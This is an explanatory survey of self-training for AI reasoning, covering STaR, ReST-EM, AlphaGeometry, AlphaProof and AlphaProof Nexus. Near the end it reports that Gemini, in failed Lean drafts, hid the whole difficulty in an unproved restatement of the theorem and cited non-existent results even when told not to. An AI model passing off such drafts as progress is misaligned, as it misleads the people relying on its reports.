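The answer key for all 9,741 CommonsenseQA training questions, each with five options, fits in less than three kilobytes. But it determines which of the model's explanations are kept, so the student learns the key's faults. In one question, Billy buys coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the options include an airport and a train station. The answer in the key is "train station". In one run, the model was given that answer as a hint, argued that people wait for flights at airports, and then answered "train station". Zelikman and colleagues warn that if a social bias helps a model match the key, STaR will amplify the bias.

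Addition doesn't need an answer key written by people, because a computer can work out any sum. Zelikman and colleagues suggest another way to do without one, treating the majority answer among many attempts as correct, but they did not test it. The verifier would then be the teacher's own consensus, which wouldn't catch any error that most attempts share.

### Expert iteration

Expert iteration inspired STaR. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* for the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The method combines an apprentice, which is a neural network that picks a move immediately, with an expert, which is a search program that simulates 10,000 continuations before it moves.

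In each round the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, and the expert chooses a move for each one. A new apprentice trains to predict the expert's choices. The expert then uses the new apprentice to guide its search towards promising moves, which makes the expert stronger and gives the next apprentice a better teacher.

That last step made a large difference in an early test, where a search steered by the network beat the same search without it in 97% of games. Doubling the number of simulations in the unsteered search, instead of steering it, won only 56%. Later apprentices, playing without search, were stronger than the experts from earlier in training. The final system won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move. Researchers at DeepMind independently developed AlphaGo Zero, which applied the same idea to Go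 with about 100,000 times as much computation in training.

STaR uses the same loop but has no expert that improves. In Hex, a better apprentice improves the search, so the practice gets harder each round, whereas STaR's answer key stays the same.

### ReST-EM and V-STaR

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied a simpler loop to much larger models. Its method, ReST-EM, samples 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem, then keeps at most ten correct ones per problem so that easy problems don't dominate the training data. Like STaR, it retrains the original model each round. It drops rationalization, which substantially increased the number of right answers with wrong reasoning in preliminary experiments.

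The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. Here the first step builds a target distribution

q(y | x) ∝ V(x, y) p(y | x),

where y is now a whole solution, p is the teacher's probability of writing it, and V is the verifier's 0-or-1 reward. The second step trains the student to match q. Suppose the teacher writes one correct solution 15% of the time, another 5% of the time, and wrong ones otherwise. The target gives the two correct solutions 75% and 25%. A correct solution that the teacher would never write stays at zero, so on the training problems themselves the procedure only shifts probability among things the teacher could already produce. Any further gain has to come from what the student carries over to other problems.

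Singh and colleagues tested this on Google's PaLM 2 models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 5.94 points for a smaller model and 6.34 for the largest. The largest reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. In programming, most of the gain came in the first round. A second round made the model worse, probably because it overfit to only 2,342 training problems.

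Singh and colleagues also found that a model trained on one model-written solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions did better than a model trained on one human solution to each. They suspect that a model learns more easily from text close to what it would write itself. Pass@k rose at every k they tested, though usually most at k = 1. One limitation they list, which also applies to STaR, is that someone has to collect a set of problems for every new task.

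ReST-EM sampled from PaLM 2 at a temperature of 0.7, one of the settings that had made GPT-J worse. PaLM 2 is a far stronger model, so perhaps fewer of its correct answers were reached by luck, but nobody tested this.

Both methods throw away failed attempts. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train a second model as a judge. Each training example pairs a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, labeled using the answer key or test suite. For each new problem, the first model writes many candidate solutions and the judge picks one. This raised accuracy by 4 to 17 points over earlier methods, and a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA2 on GSM8K. That comparison favors the smaller model, because the judge had 64 candidates to choose from. Also using the judge to select training data brought no substantial gain in the one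 task where Hosseini and colleagues tried it.

Failed attempts may be most useful where guessing is easy. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) used STaR to train a model to judge which of two chatbot answers is better, with recorded preferences as the answer key. Accuracy barely changed, ending at 67.4%, when the model trained only on reasoning that led to the recorded preference, but it rose to 73.9% when the model trained on contrasts between successful and failed reasoning.

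### The method in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use STaR itself, mostly as a baseline. *AdaSTaR* (2025) describes later variants of STaR, some of which draw several samples and skip rationalization, and some of which continue training the latest model instead of returning to the original. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether its answer is right.

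The loop is more commonly used as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, often with only one round. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, call this a standard method for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. Their agents repaired software, and a run succeeded if the repair passed the project's tests. Discarding failed runs improved the success rate by 2.4%. Keeping the failed runs but training only on the steps that a judging model rated as sound improved it by 3.7%. In *daVinci-Agency* (2026), GLM-4.6 was trained on its own outputs, and its average score across several benchmarks was 0.421 with filtering and 0.205 without. The score without filtering was much lower than the model's score before training.

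Developers also combine the loop with reinforcement learning. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical-world tasks, places the loop between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes reasoning, and a filter checks the answers. The developers then train a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the reasoning that passes, and use that copy in the second stage. The filter also favours questions on which repeated attempts agree, to guard against lucky guesses.

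*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also builds on rationalization, using one model as both student and teacher. The student receives only the problem and writes an answer. The teacher also receives a worked solution and grades every token the student wrote, as in on-policy distillation. A failed attempt therefore still produces a training signal, unlike in STaR. On three sets of competition problems, the average score of a 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 37.1% to a peak of 43.4%, against 37.7% for reinforcement learning with a 0-or-1 reward. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 64.8% with self-distillation and 64.0% with reinforcement learning.

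Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested whether the worked solution was responsible for such gains. The solution helped the teacher solve problems. On those that the 8-billion-parameter model had failed 12 times, accuracy in new attempts was zero without the solution and 58.57% with it. Yet even with the solution, the teacher flagged at most about a quarter of the student's faulty passages as wrong. Teachers that saw only the problem often trained students just as well or better. Whether or not the teacher had the solution, the largest gains came when it used extended reasoning and the student did not. Training made the student succeed more often on problems it could already sometimes solve, but did not reliably enable it to solve new ones.

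## AlphaGeometry: training data from a deduction engine

For most of its tasks, STaR relied on human-written questions and answers. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in plane geometry, was trained without any. In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) generated all its training problems and proofs with a program that contains no neural network. This program is the teacher, and the student is a small language model trained from scratch.

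The researchers generated training data with a deduction engine because very few human geometry proofs are machine-readable. At the time, even stating most olympiad geometry problems in Lean would have required a lot of groundwork, so they used a narrower language with statements such as "these three points lie on a line" and "these two angles are equal".

### What the engine can and cannot do

The program's core is a deduction engine with two parts. One applies fixed geometric rules of the form "if these facts hold, then so does this one". The other does algebra on linear equations relating angles, ratios and distances. From a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, for example, it deduces that b = d, because both 2b and 2d equal a + c. The two parts take turns until neither produces a new fact, usually within seconds. By then the engine has derived every fact that its rules can reach from the starting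 diagram.

But the engine never adds a point to the diagram, and many olympiad proofs need one. Such additions, called auxiliary constructions, are points, lines or circles that the problem doesn't mention but that connect the facts it gives. The engine can't try every possible point because there are infinitely many, and each new one allows further constructions.

### From random diagrams to training examples

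Trinh and colleagues avoided this search by drawing the extra points first and then finding the theorems whose proofs needed them. In the same way, someone who sets a factoring problem by multiplying two primes already knows the answer.

The base angles of an isosceles triangle make a small example:

1. Sample premises. The program builds a random diagram one object at a time, so that the premises can't contradict each other. Suppose it draws a triangle ABC with AB = AC, then the midpoint D of BC, then a point E on the circle through A, B and C.
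2. Deduce everything. Since D is the midpoint, BD = DC. Triangles ABD and ACD therefore have three pairs of equal sides (they share AD), so their angles at B and C are equal. D lies on BC, so angle ABC equals angle ACB. The engine also finds many other facts, some of them about E.
3. Trace back. Starting from one conclusion, here that angle ABC equals angle ACB, the program follows the deductions backwards to the premises they used. It reaches AB = AC and the midpoint D but never E, so it drops E.
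4. Label the auxiliary points. The conclusion is about A, B and C, which can be drawn without D. The program therefore moves D out of the problem and into the proof.
5. Prune. The program removes D and runs the engine again. In Trinh and colleagues' illustration the engine cannot prove the result without D, so D stays.

In general, the auxiliary constructions are the premises that the proof uses but that are not needed to draw the points in the conclusion. The finished example states a problem (in a triangle with AB = AC, prove that the base angles are equal) and gives a proof that begins by constructing D, the midpoint of BC. Other conclusions from the same diagram give different examples. If the conclusion is that AD is perpendicular to BC, D remains in the problem because the conclusion mentions it, and the proof is pure deduction.

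Trinh and colleagues sampled nearly a billion sets of premises on 100,000 processors over 72 hours. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, of which 9 million included an auxiliary construction. The longest proof had 247 steps, but most were far shorter, and only about 0.05% were longer than AlphaGeometry's average proof on the olympiad problems used to test it. None of the test problems appeared in the data.

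### How the model and engine work together

The language model has 151 million parameters. It trained first on all 100 million proofs and then on the 9 million with constructions. The engine tries each new problem first. If it can't find a proof, the model suggests a construction, and the engine tries again with the extra point. The search keeps the 512 most promising sequences of constructions at each stage and adds up to 16 constructions before stopping. A bad suggestion wastes time, but it can't make the engine accept a false proof as long as the engine is sound.

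The test set was 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main annual contest for school students, between 2000 and 2022:

| Method | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Engine, geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine, rules and algebra | 14 |
| Engine with constructions from GPT-4 | 15 |
| Engine with constructions from human-designed heuristics | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
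| AlphaGeometry, trained only on proofs with constructions | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry, without the extra training on constructions | 23 |

GPT-4 solved none of the problems when it had to write whole proofs itself. AlphaGeometry came close to the estimated score of an average gold medallist.

Proofs without constructions made up 91% of the training data. AlphaGeometry solved four fewer problems when its model was trained without them, even though the model only suggests constructions. This is probably because a new point is useful only if this particular engine can use it, and training on pure deductions helps the model learn what the engine can do. Using a fifth of the training data also reduced the score to 21, as did keeping only 8 sequences in the search instead of 512.

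One of the 25 proofs is wrong. Duan, Liang and colleagues found in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) that a step in the proof for Problem 1 of 2020 assumes that three points lie on a line without proving it. They suspect an implementation mistake. If the mistake is in the engine, some of the training proofs may contain it too.

### Would random points have done as well?

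The table suggests that the trained model added 11 solved problems, but later work without a neural network makes that less clear. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, came within four problems of AlphaGeometry using symbolic methods alone, including Wu's method, which turns a diagram into polynomial equations. Duan and colleagues built an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's. It solved 25 of the 30 problems with randomly chosen auxiliary points, and 28 with simple heuristics for choosing them, such as preferring points where three or more lines meet.

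On a harder set of 409 problems, AlphaGeometry solved 43%, adding random points solved 50%, and the heuristics solved 64%, with roughly equal numbers of engine runs. This isn't a clean test of the language model, because the new engine could also handle two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's could not. Still, much of the model's contribution in 2024 was probably to make up for a slow engine.

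*Euclid-Omni* (Li, Bi and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it keeps the engine fixed. Its new engine solved 16 of the 30 problems alone and 17 with constructions from either GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash, two general-purpose models. With a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 synthetic problems, the engine solved 22. So the trained model learned something from the synthetic data that the general-purpose models lacked, though the experiment had no random-points baseline.

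Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered only 69.6% of 1,000 synthetic calculation problems from the same project. If it had written the training solutions instead of the engine, nearly a third might have been wrong.

### AlphaGeometry 2

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same method and improves each part. The new formal language can express 88% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. The deduction engine is over 300 times faster. The training set grew to about 300 million theorems from diagrams up to twice as large, and half of the proofs now include auxiliary constructions. Several language models, all based on Google's Gemini, search for proofs in parallel and share the intermediate facts that the engine proves.

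AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of 50 problems covering all IMO geometry from those years. The first version solved 27, the new engine alone solved 16, and an average gold medallist would solve about 40.9. AlphaGeometry 2 also handled the geometry in Google DeepMind's silver-medal entry at the 2024 olympiad.

The model learned the most useful constructions quickly. After 250 training steps, a single model with the engine solved 27 of the 50 problems. But it relied heavily on repeated attempts. Chervonyi and colleagues tested their models on 26 problems that need auxiliary constructions. The models solved two using only the most probable suggestion, with no search, and nine using 32 sampled suggestions.

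Some of AlphaGeometry 2's proofs are new. One shows that a triangle is equilateral if a certain smaller triangle inside it is, a problem that the organisers considered for the 2009 olympiad but didn't use. As far as Chervonyi and colleagues know, all earlier solutions used heavier tools such as complex numbers or trigonometry. AlphaGeometry 2 used only angles and ratios, after adding a dozen or so points that most people would never think to draw.

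### Olympiad geometry since

Other groups have scaled up the method. *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (2026) describes TongGeometry, which generated 6.7 billion theorems that need auxiliary constructions. Unlike AlphaGeometry, it uses existing human problems to guide the generation. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that Seed-Geometry, the geometry part of ByteDance's theorem prover, solved 43 of the 50 problems. It also solved the geometry problem at the 2025 olympiad in two seconds, after a person had translated it.

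InternGeometry used far less synthetic data. In *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2025) started from a general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The model could propose intermediate claims as well as constructions and receive the engine's responses. They trained it on about 13,000 examples, partly by reinforcement learning on synthetic problems that grew harder as it improved. It solved 44 of the 50 problems within 256 attempts at each. The small number of examples is a little misleading, because the starting model had already learned a great deal of mathematics elsewhere.

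General models can now do without a specialised geometry system. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, which human judges marked. They scored 35 out of 42 points. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a model from the Chinese company RedNote became the first to get full marks, including on that year's geometry.

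Researchers can now also get machine-checked geometry proofs in Lean, a language AlphaGeometry's designers had avoided. *MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used general language models to translate 43 past IMO geometry problems into Lean and prove them. The system proved 29 as translated. It found counterexamples to the other 14, which usually meant the translation had left out a condition obvious from the diagram. After experts corrected those statements, the system proved them too.

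### In what sense the student exceeds its teacher

On its own, AlphaGeometry's language model does not outperform the deduction engine. Chervonyi and colleagues found that their models could write many valid individual steps but not a complete proof of an olympiad problem. The model and engine together solved 25 problems in the first version and 42 in the second, compared with 14 and 16 for the engine alone. Unlike the chess models and STaR, where the student works alone after training, AlphaGeometry still needs its teacher, the engine, for every problem it solves.

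Whether the model and the engine together solve problems that the teacher could not, even with many attempts, depends on what counts as the teacher. If the teacher is the engine alone, they clearly do, because running it again on the same diagram gives the same result. But the training data came from the engine together with a program that draws random points. Given enough time, those two could in principle find by chance any construction that the model suggests, and Duan and colleagues' results show that with a fast engine this can take surprisingly few tries. The model finds useful points sooner. On hard problems that may decide whether anyone finds a proof at all, since the number of possible combinations grows so quickly with each added point.

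The evidence that a model can exceed people is stronger here than in the earlier examples, because the first model was trained without any human proofs or problems and so can't have succeeded by copying contestants. People did write the engine's rules and choose the kinds of construction used in the random diagrams.

The data is also hard to classify as either imitation data or verified data. The engine only takes steps that its rules allow, so each step is correct without a separate verifier filtering the proofs for correctness, and the same program acts as both teacher and verifier.

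### How far the method depends on geometry

Trinh and colleagues list four things that another field would need: a formal description of its objects, a way to sample random premises, a deduction engine, and a traceback procedure for that engine. They note that combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, fell short on the first two.

The deduction engine is probably the hardest part to replace. It has to be fast because the program runs it on every random diagram and again while pruning auxiliary points. The first version of AlphaGeometry tested every subset of these points, which takes up to 1,024 runs for ten points. AlphaGeometry 2 discards points one at a time and needs about ten runs.

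The engine also has to be able to apply its rules until nothing new follows. The program keeps D in the isosceles example because the engine can't prove the result without it, and this failure shows that D is necessary only because the engine has already derived everything it can. In a field where a search can go on indefinitely, a failed search might just have run out of time, so the program couldn't tell a necessary construction from an unnecessary one.

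A deduction engine can apply all its rules and still fail to prove some true statements. AlphaGeometry 2's engine lacks some advanced techniques, such as inversion (a transformation that can turn circles into lines), and Chervonyi and colleagues attribute its failure on two of the hardest problems to this. InternGeometry, with a larger library of theorems, solved both. AlphaGeometry 2's language also cannot express inequalities, three-dimensional figures or problems with an arbitrary number of points. More synthetic data from the same engine would not remove either limit, because every training example must be something the engine can state and prove.

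## AlphaProof: learning from machine-checked proofs

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, covers more than geometry. It works in Lean, in which mathematicians have formalized algebra, analysis, number theory and much else. Lean checks proofs but mostly leaves its users to find them, so AlphaProof had to learn to search for them. Google DeepMind announced the system in July 2024. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in November 2025, as *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

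### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, definitions, theorems and proofs are all program code. Here is a theorem with its complete proof:

```lean
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two natural numbers and states the claim after the second colon. The word `by` opens the proof, which starts with one goal, a + b = b + a. The second line is a tactic, a command that carries out one step of a proof. Here `exact` supplies a theorem from the library, that the order of addition doesn't matter, and applies it to a and b. Lean checks that the result matches the goal and closes it. No goals remain, so Lean accepts the theorem.

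If the second line ended in `b a` instead of `a b`, it would prove that b + a = a + b. Most people would let that pass, but Lean would reject it because the goal is a + b = b + a.

Lean also has a tactic called `sorry`, which closes any goal without proving it, so that people can leave gaps while they work. A proof therefore counts only if it contains no `sorry`, as Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*.

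Unlike the answer keys that STaR used in training, this check covers every step, so a right answer reached by bad reasoning doesn't pass. It also needs only the statement of the problem, so a model can learn from a proof of something that nobody has proved before. It is stricter than expert review, too. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) cites a 1994 paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, that made a false claim about the Busemann–Petty problem in geometry. Another paper established the opposite answer for four dimensions in 1999.

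The software around Lean can still let errors through. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, built a small open prover modelled on AlphaProof and found that Lean REPL, a tool that lets other programs run Lean step by step, had accepted invalid proofs. They corrected the fault and now export every proof as standalone Lean code to check it again. Lean can also reject valid proofs. In the Lean Zulip Chat Archive thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (2025), a reader pasted one of AlphaProof's published proofs into Lean and got an error. Another participant pointed out that one of the tactics had since changed.

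### Eighty million statements from a million problems

Mathlib, Lean's main library, contained just over 250,000 theorems in December 2025, according to *AI for Mathematics*. That is very little data for a language model. To get more problems, Google DeepMind used autoformalization, the machine translation of mathematics into a formal language. *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes how it trained a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language. The problems ranged from middle-school exercises to olympiad questions and became about 80 million Lean statements, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026). The translator produced many versions of each problem, an average of 80. The statements came without proofs, which AlphaProof had to find.

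Lean can check that a statement is grammatical, but not that it means the same thing as the original problem. In one common test, a language model translates the Lean code back into English and the result is compared with the original, but this can miss subtle differences. A translator called Herald scored over 96% on a set of competition problems, but *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) warns that such scores can overstate reliability. It cites work in which even human experts made substantial errors when judging whether two statements matched.

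Translation errors do less harm in training than one might expect. Take the identity (a − b) + b = a, which holds for all ordinary numbers. If the translator declares a and b as natural numbers, the Lean statement is false, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. Setting a = 2 and b = 5 disproves it, since 2 − 5 is 0 and the left side is 5 instead of 2.

The disproof is sound, and a network that trains on it learns that small numbers can refute a claim about natural numbers, which is true and will help with other problems. For training, a mistranslated problem is simply a different problem, and Lean checks proofs of it as reliably as any others. But the disproof would give the wrong answer to anyone who wanted to know whether the original identity holds. Some mistranslations do waste effort, such as those that introduce contradictory assumptions. Anything follows from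 such assumptions, so a network learns very little from the proof.

Google DeepMind accordingly had people translate the problems for the 2024 olympiad by hand, although it had used machine translation for the training problems.

### The proof network and its search

AlphaProof's proof network has 3 billion parameters, according to *AI for Mathematics*. Given the remaining goals, it proposes tactics to try next and estimates how far the proof is from finished. Kripner and Straka, whose search closely follows AlphaProof's, describe how the proposals and estimates work together.

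In Lean, n + 0 = n holds by definition for every natural number n, but 0 + n = n needs a proof by induction. The tactic `induction n` replaces the claim 0 + n = n with two goals. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, and the second is 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1, with 0 + n = n available as an assumption. The search works on the two goals separately, so it doesn't lose progress on one when it fails on the other, and it can put more effort into the harder goal.

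Each round of the search has three steps:

1. Select. Starting from the theorem, follow the most promising tactics down to a goal that the search hasn't yet explored.
2. Expand. The network proposes several tactics for that goal. Lean runs each one immediately, and the search discards those that produce an error.
3. Update. The network estimates how many steps remain from each new position, and the search uses these estimates to revise its view of the tactics that led there.

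The search needs only one successful tactic to prove a goal, but if that tactic leaves several new goals, it has to prove all of them. AlphaProof can also return to an earlier goal and sample new tactics there, which helps if none of the first proposals was good.

The reward for a finished proof is −d, where d is the number of tactics along its longest branch. If the first goal in the example takes one more tactic and the second takes two, the whole proof uses four tactics, counting the induction, but d is only 3. The network therefore learns to produce short proofs and to split a problem into independent parts where it can.

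### From human proofs to its own

Google DeepMind built AlphaProof from a pretrained language model, whereas it trained AlphaGeometry's language model from scratch. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* reports that AlphaProof also learned from the human proofs in Mathlib. Kripner and Straka explain that a prover of this kind needs such a start because writing valid and varied tactics is hard, and a network that can't do it will find no proofs to learn from. They trained their own network on 10 billion tokens of mathematical text and code, then on about 258,000 proof steps from Mathlib. In its announcement, Google DeepMind acknowledges that AlphaProof would have been impossible without the contributors to Lean and Mathlib.

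In the main training, AlphaProof searched for a proof or a disproof of each translated statement. If Lean accepted either one, the network trained on it, which made it better at choosing tactics for later problems. Searching for disproofs matters because many of the translated statements are presumably false, and a prover that could only look for proofs would learn nothing from them.

A component called the matchmaker chose the problems. In Kripner and Straka's version, it gives less weight to theorems that the prover has proved several times in a row and to those it has never proved, which favors theorems at the edge of what the prover can do. STaR had no such mechanism, and its model trained on the same questions every round.

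Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on millions of problems in the weeks before the 2024 olympiad. Kripner and Straka estimate that their own system used less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computation. They also estimate that pretraining the language models behind some rival provers took roughly 10^24 FLOP, about a thousand times what their system used in total. Combining these figures gives more than 10^25 FLOP for AlphaProof, over ten times the cap on training runs that Scher and colleagues propose. The figures are rounded and rest partly on estimates of hardware use, so AlphaProof's real total could be several times lower.

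The small rebuild shows that the method works without Google DeepMind's resources, though its results are modest. After 45 hours of reinforcement learning on 96,967 translated statements, it proved 51.3% of the validation problems in MiniF2F, a benchmark of olympiad and undergraduate mathematics. It proved 50.8% of the separate test problems, with 16 attempts at each. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Seed-Prover, two provers built on large language models, score 88.1% and 99.6% on the test problems.

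### Test-time reinforcement learning

After the main training, AlphaProof did well on most benchmarks but remained stuck on the hardest problems, according to *DeepMind's latest*, a news article on the *Nature* paper. A problem that the prover never solves produces no accepted proof, so practising on it has no effect. STaR dealt with the same difficulty by showing the model the answer. AlphaProof creates easier problems that resemble the hard one and trains on those, a method called test-time reinforcement learning:

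1. Take a target statement that the ordinary search hasn't proved.
2. Generate many variants of it in Lean.
3. Run the training loop again, but only on the target and its variants.
4. Stop when Lean accepts a proof of the target.

A variant might restrict the statement to even numbers, rational numbers or numbers below some limit. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind gave these examples in a podcast, according to a participant's summary in the Lean Zulip Chat Archive (2024).

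Problem 1 of the 2024 olympiad shows why such restrictions can help. It asks for every real number α such that

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋

is a multiple of n for every positive whole number n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. A variant of the kind Kohli described would allow only whole-number values of α. Rounding then changes nothing, and the sum is α(1 + 2 + … + n), or αn(n + 1)/2. Dividing by n gives α(n + 1)/2, which is a whole number for every n exactly when α is even.

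The even numbers are also the answer to the full problem. Proving this requires ruling out every α that isn't whole, which is harder. But a network that has proved the restricted version has already worked with this sum and its divisibility. If training on that proof makes the right tactics even slightly more probable, a search that used to fail may succeed.

The drawback is that AlphaProof runs a separate round of training for a single problem. At the olympiad, it trained on variants of the contest problems during the contest.

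### The 2024 olympiad

AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, two in algebra and one in number theory. One of them was the hardest in the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem 19 seconds after receiving it in formal language. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks. Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, the top of the silver-medal range. Gold required 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached.

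The contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours each, while Google DeepMind's systems solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

AlphaProof also had help from another model in finding the answers. A question such as "find all functions with this property" can't go into Lean as a theorem until somebody fills in the answer. According to a passage from the *Nature* paper that a participant quoted on the Lean forum, Hubert and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general language model that could run Python programs, to generate hundreds of candidate answers. The correct one was among them for every problem that needed an answer. AlphaProof still had to prove it, which is most of the work in an olympiad problem. Google DeepMind's announcement, however, credits AlphaProof with determining the answers itself.

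The olympiad result is reasonably good evidence that a student can solve problems its teacher could not. The teacher is the earlier version of AlphaProof, and test-time training continued because that version hadn't found a proof. The evidence would be stronger if the earlier version also failed after three days of searching without new training, since extra search alone might have solved some problems. The result doesn't show that AlphaProof surpassed the people whose work went into it, and dozens of teenagers scored higher in far less time.

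Google DeepMind's gold-medal entry the following year did not use Lean as a checker.

### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

Hubert and colleagues acknowledged that AlphaProof was strongest on competition problems and had limitations on other kinds of difficult mathematics, according to Nature Asia (2025). AlphaProof Nexus, which Tsoukalas and colleagues described in May 2026, was Google DeepMind's attempt at research mathematics. In this system, a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, directs the work and can use AlphaProof as a tool.

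The simplest version, called the basic agent, doesn't use AlphaProof. Gemini writes a draft proof in Lean, with `sorry` wherever a piece is missing. Lean compiles the draft and returns any error messages, and Gemini edits the draft to fix them. If gaps remain when a session ends, Gemini adds a note on what it has learned, and the next session starts from there.

The full agent also lets Gemini send any gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. It runs several copies of Gemini, which share a pool of drafts. Lean can only classify a draft as finished or unfinished, so a cheaper model compares unfinished drafts and gives them chess-style ratings that determine which drafts get more work.

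Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on 353 open problems from a collection posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, or 2.5%, including two that had been open for 56 years. Each solution cost a few hundred dollars in computation, excluding the money spent on the 344 problems it failed to solve. The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences and settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years.

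Aristotle, not AlphaProof, was the first AI system to solve an open Erdős problem, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). In January 2026, Aristotle, a Lean prover from the company Harmonic, turned an informal argument by the language model GPT-5.2 Pro into a formal proof.

The solution to Erdős problem 125, one of the nine, shows how Gemini and AlphaProof divided the work. The problem concerns sums of two whole numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether these sums always make up at least some fixed share of the whole numbers up to N, once N is large enough. The agent proved that they don't. In one session, Gemini split the proof into four claims, and AlphaProof proved three of them in ten minutes. Gemini assessed the fourth as too big to prove in one piece and split it into smaller claims,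 which AlphaProof proved in under three minutes.

Bad translations do little harm in training, but they became a serious problem here because the goal was to answer the original question. The full agent first solved problem 125 under one reading of "density", a measure of how common the sums are. Mathematicians then amended the wording to specify a different kind of density, and the agent had to solve the problem again. For a problem from the mathematician Ben Green's list, the agent proved a version about real-valued functions, and Green explained that the question was meant for complex-valued ones. For the number sequences, which Gemini had translated, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms.

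Lean's strictness was useful when the agent failed. In many unsuccessful drafts, Gemini left the entire difficulty in one unproved claim that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when told not to. In others, it relied on supposedly well-known results that don't exist. A human or AI reader might have missed either flaw, but Lean requires a proof of every claim.

### The simple agent catches up

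After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried simpler agents on the nine Erdős problems that the full agent had solved, and were surprised that the basic agent solved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two of the harder problems, including problem 125, but cost roughly twice as much on most of the others. Adding only AlphaProof to the basic agent made it more efficient on two of the six problems they compared in detail and made little difference on the other four. These costs exclude AlphaProof's computation, an estimated $60 per problem, but including it would not change the outcomes.

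Neither AlphaProof on its own nor versions of the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. Success evidently depended on a strong general model that could respond to Lean's error messages.

The basic agent attempted only problems that the full agent had already solved, so nobody knows whether it would have solved any of the other 344. A later prover described in *h1* (2026) solved five of the six problems from the detailed comparison. On the sixth, problem 125, every attempt exceeded Lean's time limit, which suggests that machine checking is not always quick.

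Nexus surpassed people on the problems it solved, since nobody had solved them before, but this is weak evidence about verified training data. AlphaProof is the part of the system known to have trained on proofs that Lean accepted, and the basic agent succeeded without it. There, Lean checks drafts while the model is working and doesn't select training data. Tsoukalas and colleagues credit the basic agent's success to better language models and Lean's feedback, and they don't say how much of Gemini's ability came from training on verified answers.

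### The proofs of autumn 2026

AI models settled much more famous questions a few months later. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists heard rumours of the proof and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own first. Later that month, OpenAI's models proved that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, as Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. The hypothesis concerns the time needed to solve certain logic problems, and researchers had long used it to argue that other problems have no fast solution.

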